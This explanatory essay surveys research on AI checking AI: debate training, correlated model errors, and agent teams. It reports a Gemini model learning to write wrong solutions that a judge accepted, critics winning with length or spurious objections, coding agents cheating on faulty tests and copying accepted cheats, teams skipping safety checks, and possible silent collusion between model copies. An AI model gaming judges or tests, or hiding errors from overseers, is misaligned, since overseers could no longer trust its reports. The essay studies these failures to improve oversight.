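Google DeepMind's researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and scored it by the verdicts of a judge, a weaker Gemini model. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. Over time the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its score rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever score the solver lost. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer.

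Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers, which the researchers did only for comparison, reached 77.3%. The critic raised the peak by a modest two points, but it also kept accuracy from falling afterward. Preventing that fall may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has passed.

Without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this, but it also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped. In related work that Kenton and colleagues cite, critics learned to win with spurious objections.

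### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An AI system can't correct another system's error if it makes the same error itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded others, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

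More recent studies find the same thing in other tasks:

- **Forecasting.** The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- **Rough numerical estimates.** Different small models' errors had a correlation of 0.59 in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). At that level, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.
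- **Colombian law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't pick it out.
- **Judging answers.** The best panel of three small models in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

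Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. No vote among these models could have got those problems right. With only 17 such cases, though, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

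The obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Across 15 openly available models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families, for one way of reading the models' internal activity. For two equally accurate models, the formula gives these shares of false claims that get past both:

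| Each model's error rate | Independent errors | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Halving both error rates helps much more than switching model families. In the actual data, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, the same pairing raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%.

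Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently get the answer backwards, and these cases are likely to make up a larger proportion of shared errors as models improve.

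### When AI agents see one another's work

AI systems that work in teams can also spread bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

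Experiments in which Vaid planted the cheat rule out the possibility that some of that gap arose because certain problems make everyone more likely to cheat. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, where a sentence about how acceptance worked had already made cheating common, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

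Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed how to pass the test, so the agents may have learned the cheat from it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. These results all come from programming tasks, and agents that give advice might behave differently. They are still a reason not to show one AI adviser another's answer before it has given its own.

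Teams can also fail because every member leaves the checking to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both. Programs built by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for two other models, but small for the two least capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

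In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger they had noticed. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The teams' behavior resembles that of the human advisers who felt freer to be selfish when the client had a second adviser, though the AI agents may simply have kept to their assigned parts of the job.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Making one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any agent's work, helped with most models. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety goals worked most reliably. It restored the single agent's level of caution for every model in the sepsis task and for all but one in the news task.

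### Which conditions for a useful second opinion do AI systems meet?

AI systems meet some of the theory's conditions more easily than people do. One condition is that advisers biased in the same direction do not hear each other's advice, which a user can ensure by opening two separate conversations. A developer can also give a critic an interest directly opposed to the adviser's, as Kenton and colleagues did, whereas a client has to find a human expert who already has one.

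Separate conversations don't prevent every kind of collusion, however. Two human brokers have to agree on a lie before they can both tell it, but two copies of one model might give the same false answer without any contact, because they share the same training. Cross-verification would then reveal no mismatch.

Disagreement between AI systems is also harder to interpret, because it often comes from an honest mistake rather than a lie. A user who punished every disagreement would punish honest advisers too, so it makes more sense to treat disagreement as a reason to look at the evidence.

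The conditions about knowledge are the hardest to meet. Rules that use opposed experts to check each other work only if the client knows both biases quite precisely, and users rarely know what an AI adviser's training has made it favour. A critic must also know more than the judge, which is less likely when both are equally capable, and its errors must differ from the adviser's. Asking another leading model the same question does little to ensure that the errors differ. A checker with different evidence, such as a patient's test results or a fund's accounts, is more likely to catch a mistake that every model would make from memory.
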